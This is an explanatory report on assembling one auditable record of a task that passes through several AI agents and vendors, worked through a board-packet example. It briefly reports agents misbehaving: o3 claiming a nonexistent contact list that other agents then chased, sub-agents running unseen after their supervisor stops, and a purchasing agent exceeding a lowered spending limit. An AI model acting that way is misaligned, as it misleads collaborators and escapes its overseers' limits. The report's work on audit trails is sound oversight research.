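# Reconstructing a single auditable record of a task that spans several AI systems

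## What would a single record of a task be, and who needs one?

A single auditable record of a task is one history, assembled from the logs of every system that worked on the task, that a person who took no part in the work can read and check. AI agents have increased the need for such a record. An agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that takes actions such as querying databases, writing files, sending messages and handing work to other agents. One request can pass through several agents, some of which may belong to outside companies, and each system logs its own part.

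In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which treats accountability as a separate class of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the guidance.

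### A board packet and its nine logs

Alice asks her company's AI assistant to prepare the third-quarter board packet for the audit committee. The assistant passes her request to an orchestrator, the program that splits a task and hands out the parts. The orchestrator has one vendor's finance agent fetch the figures from the company's finance database. A second vendor's agent drafts the document and saves it in the company's document store. A third vendor's workflow service then notifies the reviewers. The orchestrator and both agents rely on the same language model, which a model provider runs on its own machines. The company's authorization server issues tokens, short-lived passes that give the agents access to the database and the document store.

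The example adapts one from *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission* (McGuinness, 2026), in which a single agent makes all the calls to a finance server, a document server and a workflow server. Even in that simpler version, an auditor finds three decisions in three systems with nothing to connect them. Outside vendors add another difficulty because the logs belong to different organisations.

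| | Log store | Custodian | What its entries can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat interface | Alice's company | What Alice asked for and approved |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Alice's company | How it split the task, and which agent got which part |
| 3 | Authorization server | Alice's company | Which agent received a token, when, and for what |
| 4 | Finance database | Alice's company | Which queries ran, and under which account |
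| 5 | Document store | Alice's company | Who created and changed the draft |
| 6 | Finance agent | Finance-agent vendor | The instructions it received and the queries it sent |
| 7 | Drafting agent | Drafting-agent vendor | The material it worked from and the files it wrote |
| 8 | Workflow service | Workflow vendor | Whom it notified, and when |
| 9 | Language model | Model provider | The text that went into the model and the text that came out |

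A log store is a place where such entries are stored and can be queried. Its custodian is the organisation that controls the store and access to it. Alice's company can open five of the nine log stores on its own, but has to ask four suppliers for access to the other four. This is a modest task, and if the drafting agent had also used an outside search service, there would be a tenth log store and a sixth custodian.

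### From log entries to an audit trail

The finance agent makes a tool call to get the quarter's revenue from the database. The model produces the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the call. When the orchestrator gives the finance agent that job, it delegates, handing over part of the task along with some of the authority to do it. The delegation chain runs from Alice to the orchestrator, then to the finance agent, and finally to the database.

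A log is the list in which a system records events like these, and an event record is one entry in the list. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that act across company boundaries, in which the organisation that receives a request records the identifier of the agent that made it, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments, and then signs the entry. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Someone who reads only the log does not see the arguments, but an auditor who later obtains them can confirm that they are the ones the agent used, because the same arguments always produce the same hash and different arguments practically never do.

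For the board packet, an entry of this kind would record that the finance agent called the query tool at 10:31, along with the agent's model and a fingerprint of the call's arguments. It would not show that the orchestrator had sent the agent or that Alice had asked for anything. The entry can include who delegated to whom, but the simulation behind *ATI* does not capture this yet.

That omission matters because event records form an audit trail only if a reader can use them to follow an activity from beginning to end. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a single data change can begin with a person's request and then pass through an orchestrator, a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and a tool adapter. Each of them presents a valid identity, but nothing preserves the link from the change back to the request. The paper calls this the attribution gap.

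Nobody has measured well how common the gap is. The same paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It suggests that, if the figure is representative, accountability is missing from about three quarters of deployments. That reads too much into the number, because the survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that can trace agents' actions in most but not all of its environments would still fall among the other 72%.

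### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. The paper divides this property into five dimensions. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

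Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now has to conduct an audit, which means finding out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Whether the audit can succeed depends on auditability, which the company cannot add afterward because an investigator cannot recreate evidence that no system captured.

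The central claim of *Auditable Agents* is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because accountability here means what an auditor can establish from evidence. Ordinary legal responsibility is less strict. A court might hold Alice's company liable for a leaked board packet even if nobody discovers which agent leaked it. But without that evidence, the company can't recover the money from the right vendor or repair the part that failed.

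It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. Nian and colleagues make auditability depend on thresholds chosen separately for each deployment, but they offer no empirical guidance for choosing them. They also acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

Engineers already collect a great deal of data about their agents for debugging, but it can lack what an auditor needs. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a display of such data, a timeline of an agent's steps that shows the arguments and output of each tool call, any errors, how long each step took and where steps overlapped. An engineer who wants to know why the board packet took twenty minutes has most of what she needs there. An auditor of the same run wants to know whether Alice approved this particular query or only a narrower one, and whether anyone could have edited the entry since.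 Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can hold every prompt and tool name and still lack the approvals, the callers' identities, the categories of data involved and any protection against later changes.

An engineer might fairly caution against overstating the contrast, because debugging data is sometimes the richer of the two.

OpenAI's display keeps the full arguments of a tool call, while an *ATI* entry keeps only their fingerprint. An auditor of the board packet would want both records, but would give less weight to one that its custodian could have edited without detection.

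### Who asks for the record

Suppose the finished packet quotes a large customer's credit terms, and the notification, with a link to the document, goes to four people, one of whom is not on the audit committee. At least five kinds of people may now want the history of the task, for different reasons.

The incident responder has to contain the damage, so she asks which systems the task touched, which agents still hold working tokens and who has opened the document. She needs an answer within hours and can accept a rough one.

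The company's internal auditor later asks whether the agents stayed within what Alice approved. McGuinness describes a similar case, in which an agent decides two hours into the work that the packet needs data on key accounts from the customer-management system, which is outside the approved task. The system denies access, the user declines to widen the task, and a week later a governance reviewer wants to know what the agent did. McGuinness proposes an object called a Mission that names the approved task, with every token and decision referring to it. Without something like it, the reviewer has to match token logs, access denials and each system's own entries by their approximate times.

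A regulator is more interested in the company than in the agents, and wants to know whether the company can show, from records made at the time, that its controls worked. A record of tool calls alone can't show that. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that the audit trail should also include the policies in force, the approvals people gave, and any exceptions, with the name of the person who granted each exception and the reason for it.

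If the customer sues, the court has to determine whose act caused the loss, relying on logs written by the parties that may be at fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each participant sign the record of what its own agents did. According to the paper, a signature commits the signer to that account, though it does not prove that the action happened. The workflow vendor, for example, cannot later give the court a different account.

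The customer wants to know what happened to its information and who is accountable, but it is in the worst position to find out because it controls none of the nine log stores.

### What "reconstructable" means

A joined record is the single history that would serve all five. The custodians can each keep their own logs instead of sharing a central database, as long as someone with the right to do so can assemble the entries when a question arises. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), another paper led by Nian, sets the standard that an outsider who did not watch the agents work should be able to reconstruct the events using only evidence they can verify independently. For a task that spans several systems, the outsider should be able to establish what happened, in what order, on whose authority, and what remains unknown.

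"What happened" covers actions, not everything that went on inside a model. Nian and colleagues limit the audit to actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and delegations. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* recommends also logging an agent's complete chain of reasoning. That text may help explain a strange decision, but an auditor doesn't need it to establish that the finance agent ran a query and that Alice had approved it.

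Order matters because the same events can be acceptable in one sequence and not in another. There is no problem if the workflow service notified the reviewers after Alice approved the draft, but if it notified them first, her approval was only a formality.

A valid token does not by itself establish authority. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the standard that many services use to issue tokens, points out that every token can be valid and every request within its permitted scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. The record also has to distinguish the person a task serves from the person who approved it. Alice is both in the sample record for the board packet in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction for Agents* (McGuinness, 2026), but an executive's assistant might well approve a task on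 the executive's behalf.

The requirement to state what remains unknown is the easiest to neglect. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not contain enough information to decide. An auditor without the third option will be tempted to treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

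An honest reconstruction of Alice's task might therefore read as follows. Alice asked for the packet at 10:02 and approved the use of third-quarter figures. The orchestrator delegated the query to the finance agent, the authorization server issued a token for it, and the agent's and database's logs both show that one query ran, at 10:31. The drafting agent created the document after the figures came back. At 10:50 the orchestrator sent the workflow service a request to notify the audit committee, and the service sent four notices, one of them to a person outside the committee. It is not known who added that person's address, because the orchestrator's log contains no list of names and the workflow vendor's log contains the four addresses but not where they came from.

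## Why does the trail break when a task crosses systems?

Whoever reconstructed Alice's task could not find out who had added the outsider's address to the notification. The orchestrator and the workflow service had each logged what their own operators needed, and neither log had failed, but no entry in either log referred to an entry in the other.

*The Audit Trail Mismatch*, an engineering blog post, describes the same problem. A regulator asks whether a user authorised a transaction, and six hours later three engineers are still trying to match a chat log, an agent's log and a tool's log. The story is an illustration rather than a documented case, but the post argues convincingly that each team's log is fine on its own and nobody is responsible for combining them.

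Some causes are technical and would remain even if Alice's company owned all nine log stores. Others come from contracts, secrecy and the division of responsibility, and a common log format would not remove them.

### Identifiers, callers and field names

Each system assigns its own identifier to its part of a task. The chat interface assigns one to Alice's message, the orchestrator assigns another to the job, and the authorization server and database assign their own to the token and the query. In *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a request to email a report to a chief financial officer leaves entries in four logs, each under a different identifier. The chat interface does not pass on its identifier, the software that calls the tool does not forward the agent's, and the email provider assigns a new one to the message.

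Tokens don't connect the systems' records to a shared task. According to *The Two Paths, in Brief*, the user's approval of a task exists in today's systems only inside the application, and tokens do not describe it. *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* notes that under OAuth, the token standard, programs request detailed permissions in a format that lists the actions they want to take but does not separately represent the task those actions serve. The finance agent and the drafting agent could get their tokens from the same server ten minutes apart, and nothing in either token would identify the packet.

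A receiving system usually records only its immediate caller. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that in a conventional application, a changed record can be traced to a login session and then to a person, all within one organisation. Here, the database's entry for the board packet leads only to the finance agent. To trace the entry to Alice, an auditor needs the vendor's log, then the orchestrator's, then the chat interface's, and the attribution gap opens wherever one of those steps fails.

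Shared accounts make even the latest caller hard to identify. If the finance agent serves a whole department through one database account, every query is logged under the same name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as a lapse in controls because mature standards already offer ways to prevent it. It seems to be common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity-software company Aembit, in which 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic accounts and 31% said agents sometimes ran under a human user's identity. Using a human's identity can mislead an auditor more, because the log then shows Alice's name on a query she never typed.

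Log formats differ because the logs serve different purposes. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes software that runs models and logs details of each run, policy engines that log the rules they applied, and monitoring platforms that log system health and data movement. Governance frameworks prescribe what an organisation should record, but not a data model for recording it.

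Fields that share a name but differ in meaning are harder for a program to reconcile than different date formats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this semantic divergence. A join on such fields can run without errors and still produce meaningless results. For example, "user" might mean Alice in the chat log, the finance agent in the database log, and Alice's company, the paying customer, in the workflow vendor's log. "Complete" might mean that the workflow service accepted the request or that all four notices went out.

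### How a query lands in the wrong task

Without a shared identifier, an auditor falls back on the user's name and the approximate time. That can work while Alice has only one task running. Suppose that on the same morning she also asked for a credit review of the company's largest customers. The orchestrator gave both jobs to the finance agent, which queries the database under Alice's name. The company can open two of the relevant log stores, and they contain these entries:

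| Time | Log store | Entry | Task it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30:10 | Orchestrator | Job 71 to finance agent, user Alice | Board packet |
| 10:30:40 | Orchestrator | Job 72 to finance agent, user Alice | Credit review |
| 10:30:52 | Database | Query 5510, user Alice | Credit review |
| 10:31:02 | Database | Query 5511, user Alice | Board packet |

Neither log contains the last column for the database's entries. The credit query arrived first because the agent prepared it in 12 seconds but spent 52 seconds finding the right tables for the revenue query.

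An auditor who pairs jobs and queries in order gets both pairs wrong, putting the credit query in the board packet and the revenue query in the credit review. If she instead assigns each query to the most recent job, both go in the credit review, and the packet's figures appear to have no source. If she accepts any query within a minute of a job, she has four possible pairings. With a 15-second window, she gets one correct match, but the board packet's query is missing from the record.

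She might catch the error by reading the queries, since one is for revenue and the other for credit terms. But she is investigating because the finished packet quotes a customer's credit terms. Suppose the drafting agent had copied them from last quarter's packet. Pairing the entries in order would then lead her to conclude, plausibly but wrongly, that the finance agent fetched data Alice had not approved, and the company would complain to the wrong vendor. Nothing would alert her to the mistake because, as *The Audit Trail Mismatch* warns, this kind of join returns the wrong row silently.

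The risk of matching the wrong query grows with traffic. If an account produces unrelated queries at an average rate of *r* per minute, a search window of *w* minutes will contain an average of *r* × *w* wrong candidates. For example, if a shared account produces two unrelated queries a minute and the search covers one minute on either side of an event, the window will contain four wrong candidates on average. If those queries arrive at random, the chance that the window contains none is *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%.

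All the clocks in this example were correct, but real clocks disagree. The engineers in the blog post find that the agent's timestamps drift from the chat log's by several hundred milliseconds. An error of that size hardly affects a search over whole minutes, but it matters when an agent makes several calls in a second, because an effect can then appear to precede its cause. If the workflow vendor's clock ran half a second slow, its log could show the notices going out before the orchestrator asked for them. Engineers have remedies for clock error, but none would have helped with Alice's two queries, which really did arrive in that order.

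### Entries that disappear and entries nobody writes

Even a perfect identifier is useless if the log entry that carried it is missing. Nian and colleagues regard missing or detached logs as a structural feature of realistic agent deployments rather than an edge case. Operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces (a trace is the set of timed operations belonging to one request) because storing all of them is expensive. If the finance, drafting and workflow vendors each independently kept one trace in ten, all three would have traces for only one board packet in a thousand. The systems can keep the same traces if they pass the sampling decision along with the request and every vendor honours it.

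Sampling traces works for an engineer looking for a recurring fault, since another example will turn up soon, but an auditor needs one particular run, which may not be in the sample. Companies often keep complete audit logs separately, but these logs don't help if only the traces recorded the links between steps.

A single supplier's short retention period can also break the trail. If the customer complains six weeks after the packet went out and the workflow vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the four addresses are gone, even if Alice's company keeps its own logs for a year, as the law sometimes requires. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reconstruction requires every intermediate log to remain available, consistent and searchable for as long as investigators may need it.

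Some systems disappear before anyone thinks about keeping their records. The drafting agent might start a sub-agent to check the footnotes, run it for forty seconds in a temporary environment, and then delete the environment and the log inside it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent created for part of a task may exist only briefly, while its records have to be kept long after it is gone.

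Even if other systems' logs record the sub-agent's actions, the reasons for them may be lost. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an agent's grounds for considering an action permitted are in its prompts, context and reasoning, which the system discards when the task ends. The execution log can still show that the sub-agent opened last quarter's packet, but not why it was entitled to.

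Sub-agents can also keep running unseen after the supervising agent that launched them stops, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. An auditor who takes the supervisor's last entry as the end of the task would miss anything the sub-agents did afterwards. The report recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because two identical sub-agents otherwise look like one.

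Other events may never get an entry that an auditor could recognise. If the orchestrator's request to the workflow service had timed out and the orchestrator had sent it again, the workflow log might show eight notices against a single request in the orchestrator's log. An auditor could not then tell a repeated message from a second decision. Fallbacks are even harder to spot. If the drafting agent switched to a weaker language model because the usual one was overloaded, and the log recorded only "model call succeeded", an auditor would miss a possible reason for a bad draft.

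Approval records often lack information an auditor needs. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a log that contains the entry "payment executed" but has no clear link to the person who approved the payment. A recorded click helps only if the auditor also knows what the person saw before clicking. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a scenario in which "Schedule follow-up emails" on an approval screen covers five tools, including a query on a database of 50,000 customer records. The researchers generated their threats with AI assistance and had a specialist review them, so the scenario illustrates a possible failure but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

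Work can also outlast the session in which it began. Alice might start the packet on her laptop, pause while she waits for a late figure, and resume on her phone the next morning. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* notes that the software running an agent can carry work across restarts, devices and sub-agents. If each session has its own identifier, a search for the first session's identifier will miss all of the second day's work.

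Permissions may change during a task. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor would mistake this for an ordinary purchase if she found only the original limit, or for a flagrant breach if she found only the current one. To understand the failure, she needs to know both limits, when the limit changed and when the agent checked it.

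The last break comes when people or agents copy the output somewhere else. A committee member pastes a revenue figure from the packet into an email, and a colleague pastes it from there into a support ticket. The email has a sender, time and message identifier, and the ticket has a number, but neither refers to the document or to query 5511.

The trail broke in mid-2025 in the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents worked together on shared tasks. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name like that of an exported mailing list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list. That report suggests labelling shared files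 with their creator and the evidence behind them. A creation time alone would not have connected the file to o3's original claim.

### What agents add to an old problem

Many of these problems also exist in ordinary distributed software, which has separate identifiers, inaccurate clocks, sampled traces, retries and logs that expire. *The Audit Trail Mismatch* notes that three of the four logs in its example predate the agent by years.

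Ordinary software, however, usually follows a path set in advance. If an online order always passes from the shop to the payment processor and then to the warehouse, an auditor knows which three entries to expect and notices when one is missing. An orchestrator can choose its path during the task. It may send the finance agent to the database one quarter and have the drafting agent reuse an old spreadsheet the next. If the database log has no entry, the auditor cannot tell whether the query went unlogged or never happened.

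This also undermines attempts to score a record for completeness. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* points out that an existing method for judging whether evidence is sufficient assumes a known list of required fields, but the evidence needed changes when an agent divides the same task differently. Authority can also shift during the run. Kühlewind and Birkholz contrast older delegated workflows, which define permission changes in advance, with agent systems in which those changes arise from the agents' decisions, further delegation and people's responses.

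A company can avoid part of the difficulty by fixing the order of steps and letting the models work only within each step. Doing so gives up some of the flexibility it bought agents for, which may be worthwhile for a task like a quarterly board packet.

Handoffs in ordinary language can also lose part of what was approved. Alice approved the use of third-quarter figures, but the orchestrator might tell the finance agent to "get the numbers for the board packet" without specifying the quarter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that agents in the middle of a chain may discard or summarise the approved task. If the log keeps both the approval and the instruction, a careful reader can find the change. Conventional software would more likely have passed the quarter as a separate field, and a program could have compared the approved and requested quarters automatically.

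Free text can also carry information that nobody meant to send. If the finance agent's reply contained notes with the customer's credit terms, the drafting agent would have no reliable way to tell whether the sender had included them on purpose. The log would contain the notes but no entry for a disclosure of credit terms, so an auditor would have to know what to look for.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three cases. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. Better logging can't find a decisive step in the third case, where responsibility attaches only to the participating agents as a group.

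### Contracts, secrets and the missing owner

Even if the engineers solved all of this, Alice's company would still need other organisations to share their logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that, by default, each organisation keeps its logs, identities and monitoring within its own boundary, and outsiders cannot inspect how its agents are built or what state they are in. Alice's company can only ask for the workflow vendor's log entries unless the contract gives it a right to them.

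The vendor may have good reasons to refuse. The finance agent's log could reveal the instructions and methods that the vendor sells, and the same log store may hold other customers' data. Releasing only the entries for Alice's task would address much of that concern, but without a task identifier the vendor can't easily tell which entries those are.

Sometimes the records are split deliberately. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines an identity system for agents in China that divides the link between an agent and a person across two agencies. One agency logs which agent's reference number it handed over and on what authority, and the other logs which number it matched to an identity. No single party, including an oversight body, can currently combine the logs into a complete trail, because anyone who could would hold both halves of the link. The paper withdraws any claim that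 the system can be audited from end to end. It proposes an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs, but acknowledges that stronger auditing would partly weaken the privacy that the split protects.

Standards might make voluntary cooperation easier, but no one is responsible for developing them either. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a meeting to form a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kühlewind argued that logs, tracing systems and authorization each capture one aspect of what happened, but that there was no common way to connect them across organisations. The Task Force declined the request on 6 July 2026, according to its records. The September draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual submission with no formal standing as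 a standard.

### How many organisations can follow the trail?

The 28% figure from the previous section comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The Alliance, an industry non-profit, received 285 responses from IT and security professionals to an online survey in September and October 2025. According to its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), Strata Identity paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Strata sells software for managing identities across different computing environments, so it profits if readers conclude that their current systems can't trace agents.

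The finding also differs slightly from the version in circulation. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" across all environments, 46% could in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), a promotional page, changes "a human or system" to "a human sponsor", and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* repeats that wording. Tracing a query to the finance agent's account would satisfy the original wording without revealing that Alice had asked for anything, so the share of organisations that can trace every action to a person could be well below 28%.

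The survey is weak evidence about tasks like the board packet. It records what about 80 people out of 285 believed their organisations could do, and nobody tested whether they were right. Only 40% of organisations had agents in production, so some answers may describe pilots or plans. "All environments" also seems to mean an organisation's own clouds and data centres, whereas four of the board packet's nine log stores belong to suppliers. The result still suggests that many security staff doubt they can follow agents even inside their own organisations' systems. Responsibility for agents is also spread across different teams. According to Strata Identity's page, it lies with security teams in 39% of cases, IT in 32% and AI functions in 13%.

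The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in the Aembit survey cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break gives the wording as "cannot very clearly distinguish", which could include respondents who can tell them apart fairly well. Either wording suggests that an auditor would have trouble joining logs by user name.

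## How many systems must an auditor query?

None of these surveys covered how many systems an auditor would have to search to follow one task. For the board packet, she may have to search one, two or nine, depending on what she wants to know. She can find the names of the people who received the link in the workflow service's log, but she needs all nine log stores for the full history.

### Stores, custodians and discoveries

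The more log stores an auditor has to query, the more searching and matching she has to do. Each custodian whose consent she needs is another organisation that can delay or refuse her request. Some stores may hold records of part of the task without her knowing about them at the start. The more stores she has to discover, the likelier she is to miss one without realising it.

An auditor must query nine stores held by five custodians, including Alice's own company, to get the full history of the board packet. How many of these the auditor has to discover depends on where they start. An internal auditor with a list of the company's systems and its supplier contracts might have nothing to discover. The customer whose credit terms leaked may have only the packet and would have to discover all the stores and custodians behind it.

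Finding every store can be slow because the records in one often point to another. An auditor who knows all four suppliers at the start can write to them on the same day and, if each takes ten days to answer, have every reply in ten days. If she learns of each supplier only from the previous one's log, the replies take forty days. By then, a workflow vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days will no longer have those for the task.

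An auditor who relies on a company's own list of agents may miss many of them. This Week Health's *50 Agents on Paper. An Audit Finds 76* (2026), a podcast episode about hospital technology, describes an organisation that might report 50 agents when an audit would find 76. The example is anecdotal, but about a third of the agents in it would be missing from the list.

The total of nine is a simplification. The draft standard *AI-Auth* (2026), posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that managing agents' identities and permissions may be split among identity providers, provisioning services, authorization servers, policy engines and the points that enforce decisions. If Alice's company ran these as five separate systems, each with its own log, the single authorization-server entry would become five and the total would rise to thirteen, though the number of custodians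 would still be five.

### The smallest set that answers a question

The minimum number of log stores an auditor must query is the size of the smallest group of stores whose fields together include every record field needed to answer the question. Finding that group is a set-cover problem.

| Question about the board packet | Smallest set of log stores | Stores | Custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the link? | Workflow service | 1 | 1 |
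| Did the revenue query stay within the token's limits? | Authorization server, finance database | 2 | 1 |
| Did Alice approve the notification? | Chat interface, workflow service | 2 | 2 |
| What is the full history of the task? | All nine | 9 | 5 |

To answer the question about Alice's approval, an auditor must query two stores because the chat log records what she approved and the workflow log records who was notified. Two stores are enough only if the auditor can tell that the two entries belong to the same task. If the entries have no identifier in common, the auditor also needs the orchestrator's log to connect them, and the minimum becomes three. The fields in *F* must therefore include the links between records as well as the facts.

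An auditor with a narrower question might not need to query the workflow vendor. If they only need to know whether Alice approved the orchestrator's request to notify the committee, the chat and orchestrator logs are enough, and her company controls both.

In this example, the auditor needs all nine stores to reconstruct the full history because each contains something that none of the others does. The language model's log is the easiest to do without. If the orchestrator and both agents logged everything they sent to the model and everything it returned, the auditor would need only eight stores and four custodians.

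Finding a smallest set of stores can take a lot of computation when there are many, but a program can check all 511 combinations of nine stores almost instantly. Finding out which fields each log contains is harder. An auditor may also not know which fields she needs until she has started. To trace the leaked credit terms, for example, she would begin with the drafting agent's log. If it shows that the agent copied the terms from last quarter's packet, that log is enough to establish the immediate source. If it shows that they arrived in the finance agent's reply, she also needs the finance agent's log.

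Querying fewer stores is not always less work. The revenue query appears in both the finance agent's log and the database's log, so the auditor can get its text from either. She would normally choose the database because her company owns it. She might even prefer to query three stores that her company owns rather than two that belong to suppliers.

The auditor may also want to query more than the minimum number of systems. The smallest set often has only one custodian for each fact, which is a poor basis for a dispute if that custodian may be at fault. Requiring two custodians for every important fact makes the set larger and is sometimes impossible. For example, the only other log likely to contain what the drafting agent read is the model provider's, because the agent would have passed the material to the model.

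Business questions can have the same structure. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents worked in Salesforce, Oracle, SAP and Workday. Each agent acted within its permissions, but on 87 deals the company paid more in sales commission than it earned after outside costs, and nobody noticed for nine months.

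Finding those cases required comparing revenue in Oracle with the cost of outside services in SAP and commissions in Workday. On that description, an auditor could have found them by querying three systems, although the transactions ran through four. The article comes from PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on such controls, and does not say how many log stores the four platforms kept.

### What each extra store costs

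Suppose, for illustration, that each store still has its part of the task with probability *p* when the auditor asks for it, and that the stores fail independently. All *n* parts then survive with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, an auditor whose question needs two stores has a 90% chance of finding both parts. The chance of a complete record is 63% for nine stores and 54% for twelve. For a 95% chance of getting all nine parts, each store would need to be about 99.4% reliable.

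In practice, several stores can lose records for the same reason. Suppose the company's five stores share an archive that has a 95% chance of surviving, so their five parts are either all kept or all lost. There are now five independent chances of failure instead of nine, and the probability of a complete record rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. The average loss is still 0.45 parts out of nine, but losses are less frequent and larger on average.

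If each store has a 95% chance of returning its part, but the auditor doesn't know how the stores' failures are related, the chance of getting all nine parts could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. It is 55% if no two stores ever fail together, and 95% if they always fail together.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a hypothetical discrimination inquiry in which investigators need a year of decisions from 45 agents, but retention policies have already deleted the first six months. This one cause affected many logs, and making any individual log more reliable would not have helped, because the deletion was deliberate.

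Nine parts also need at least eight joins. If each join is right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, all eight are right 85% of the time. Combined with the 63% chance that all nine parts survive, this gives the auditor about a 54% chance of a complete and correctly joined record. Join errors can also have a common cause. When two tasks share a database account, as Alice's did, every entry under that account could be matched to the wrong task.

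Duplicate records make a fact more likely to survive. If two stores hold the same fact and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one copy survives is 99.75%. An auditor may query only the smallest set, but a company that stored only that set would be more likely to lose facts.

### Where to keep the records

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend both shared identifiers and centralised logging, which reduce different parts of the auditor's work. The table compares five arrangements for an auditor who wants the full history of the board packet and starts with only the finished document and access to the document store. In any arrangement with an index or collector, Alice's company runs it.

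| Arrangement | Log stores queried | Custodians asked during the audit | Stores to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared identifier | 9, by time and account | 5 | 8 |
| Shared identifier, separate stores | 9, by exact identifier | 5 | 8 |
| Index of where the records are | 9, plus the index | 5 | 0, if the index is complete |
| Central collector | 1, plus checks against the sources | 1, plus any needed for the checks | 0, if every system reports to it |
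| Signed bundle that travels with the task | 0, for what the bundle contains | 1, whoever holds the bundle | 0, for what the bundle contains |

A shared identifier doesn't reduce any of the three counts for the full history. The auditor still makes nine queries, but each returns the entries for Alice's packet rather than everything the finance agent did around 10:31.

The identifier can make a larger difference to narrower questions. With McGuinness's Mission, the governance reviewer in *The Two Paths, in Brief* needs two kinds of record instead of four: the Mission's history and the decisions to allow or deny individual calls.

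The two kinds of record may be spread across more than two log stores. A diagram in the same post gives each server its own decision service, so a task that uses three servers could have three decision logs in addition to the Mission's history. *The Two Paths* also lets each server use a different identifier for the task, for privacy, in which case the auditor has to ask the service that holds the Mission to match them. According to *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, the core design protects decision records only where they are stored, and proof that an outsider can verify elsewhere is optional. An auditor would still have to query each store to get the records.

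An index removes the need for discovery if it lists every place where the task left a record. The sample Mission in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* could serve as a partial index because it lists the finance, document and workflow servers that the agent may use. It doesn't list the agent vendors or the model provider, and it shows where the agent had permission to act, which may differ from where it acted.

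Links inside the records can also show an auditor which records to ask for, without a central index. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires each record to identify the ones before, after and alongside it in the workflow, even when those are unavailable. The auditor would still have to follow the links from store to store, but if the workflow vendor refused to open its log, she would know which record was missing.

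*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes leaving each organisation's signed records where they are and connecting them through a shared system of identities. That avoids sending everything to one company, but an auditor still needs access to every organisation's records.

A central collector receives copies of the records during the task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an audit trail that includes orchestrator decisions, calls to models and tools, policy decisions, the results of human review, and measurements from individual machines. An auditor could then retrieve the full history with one query. Before the task starts, the suppliers have to agree to send their records, so they negotiate consent in the contract rather than during the audit.

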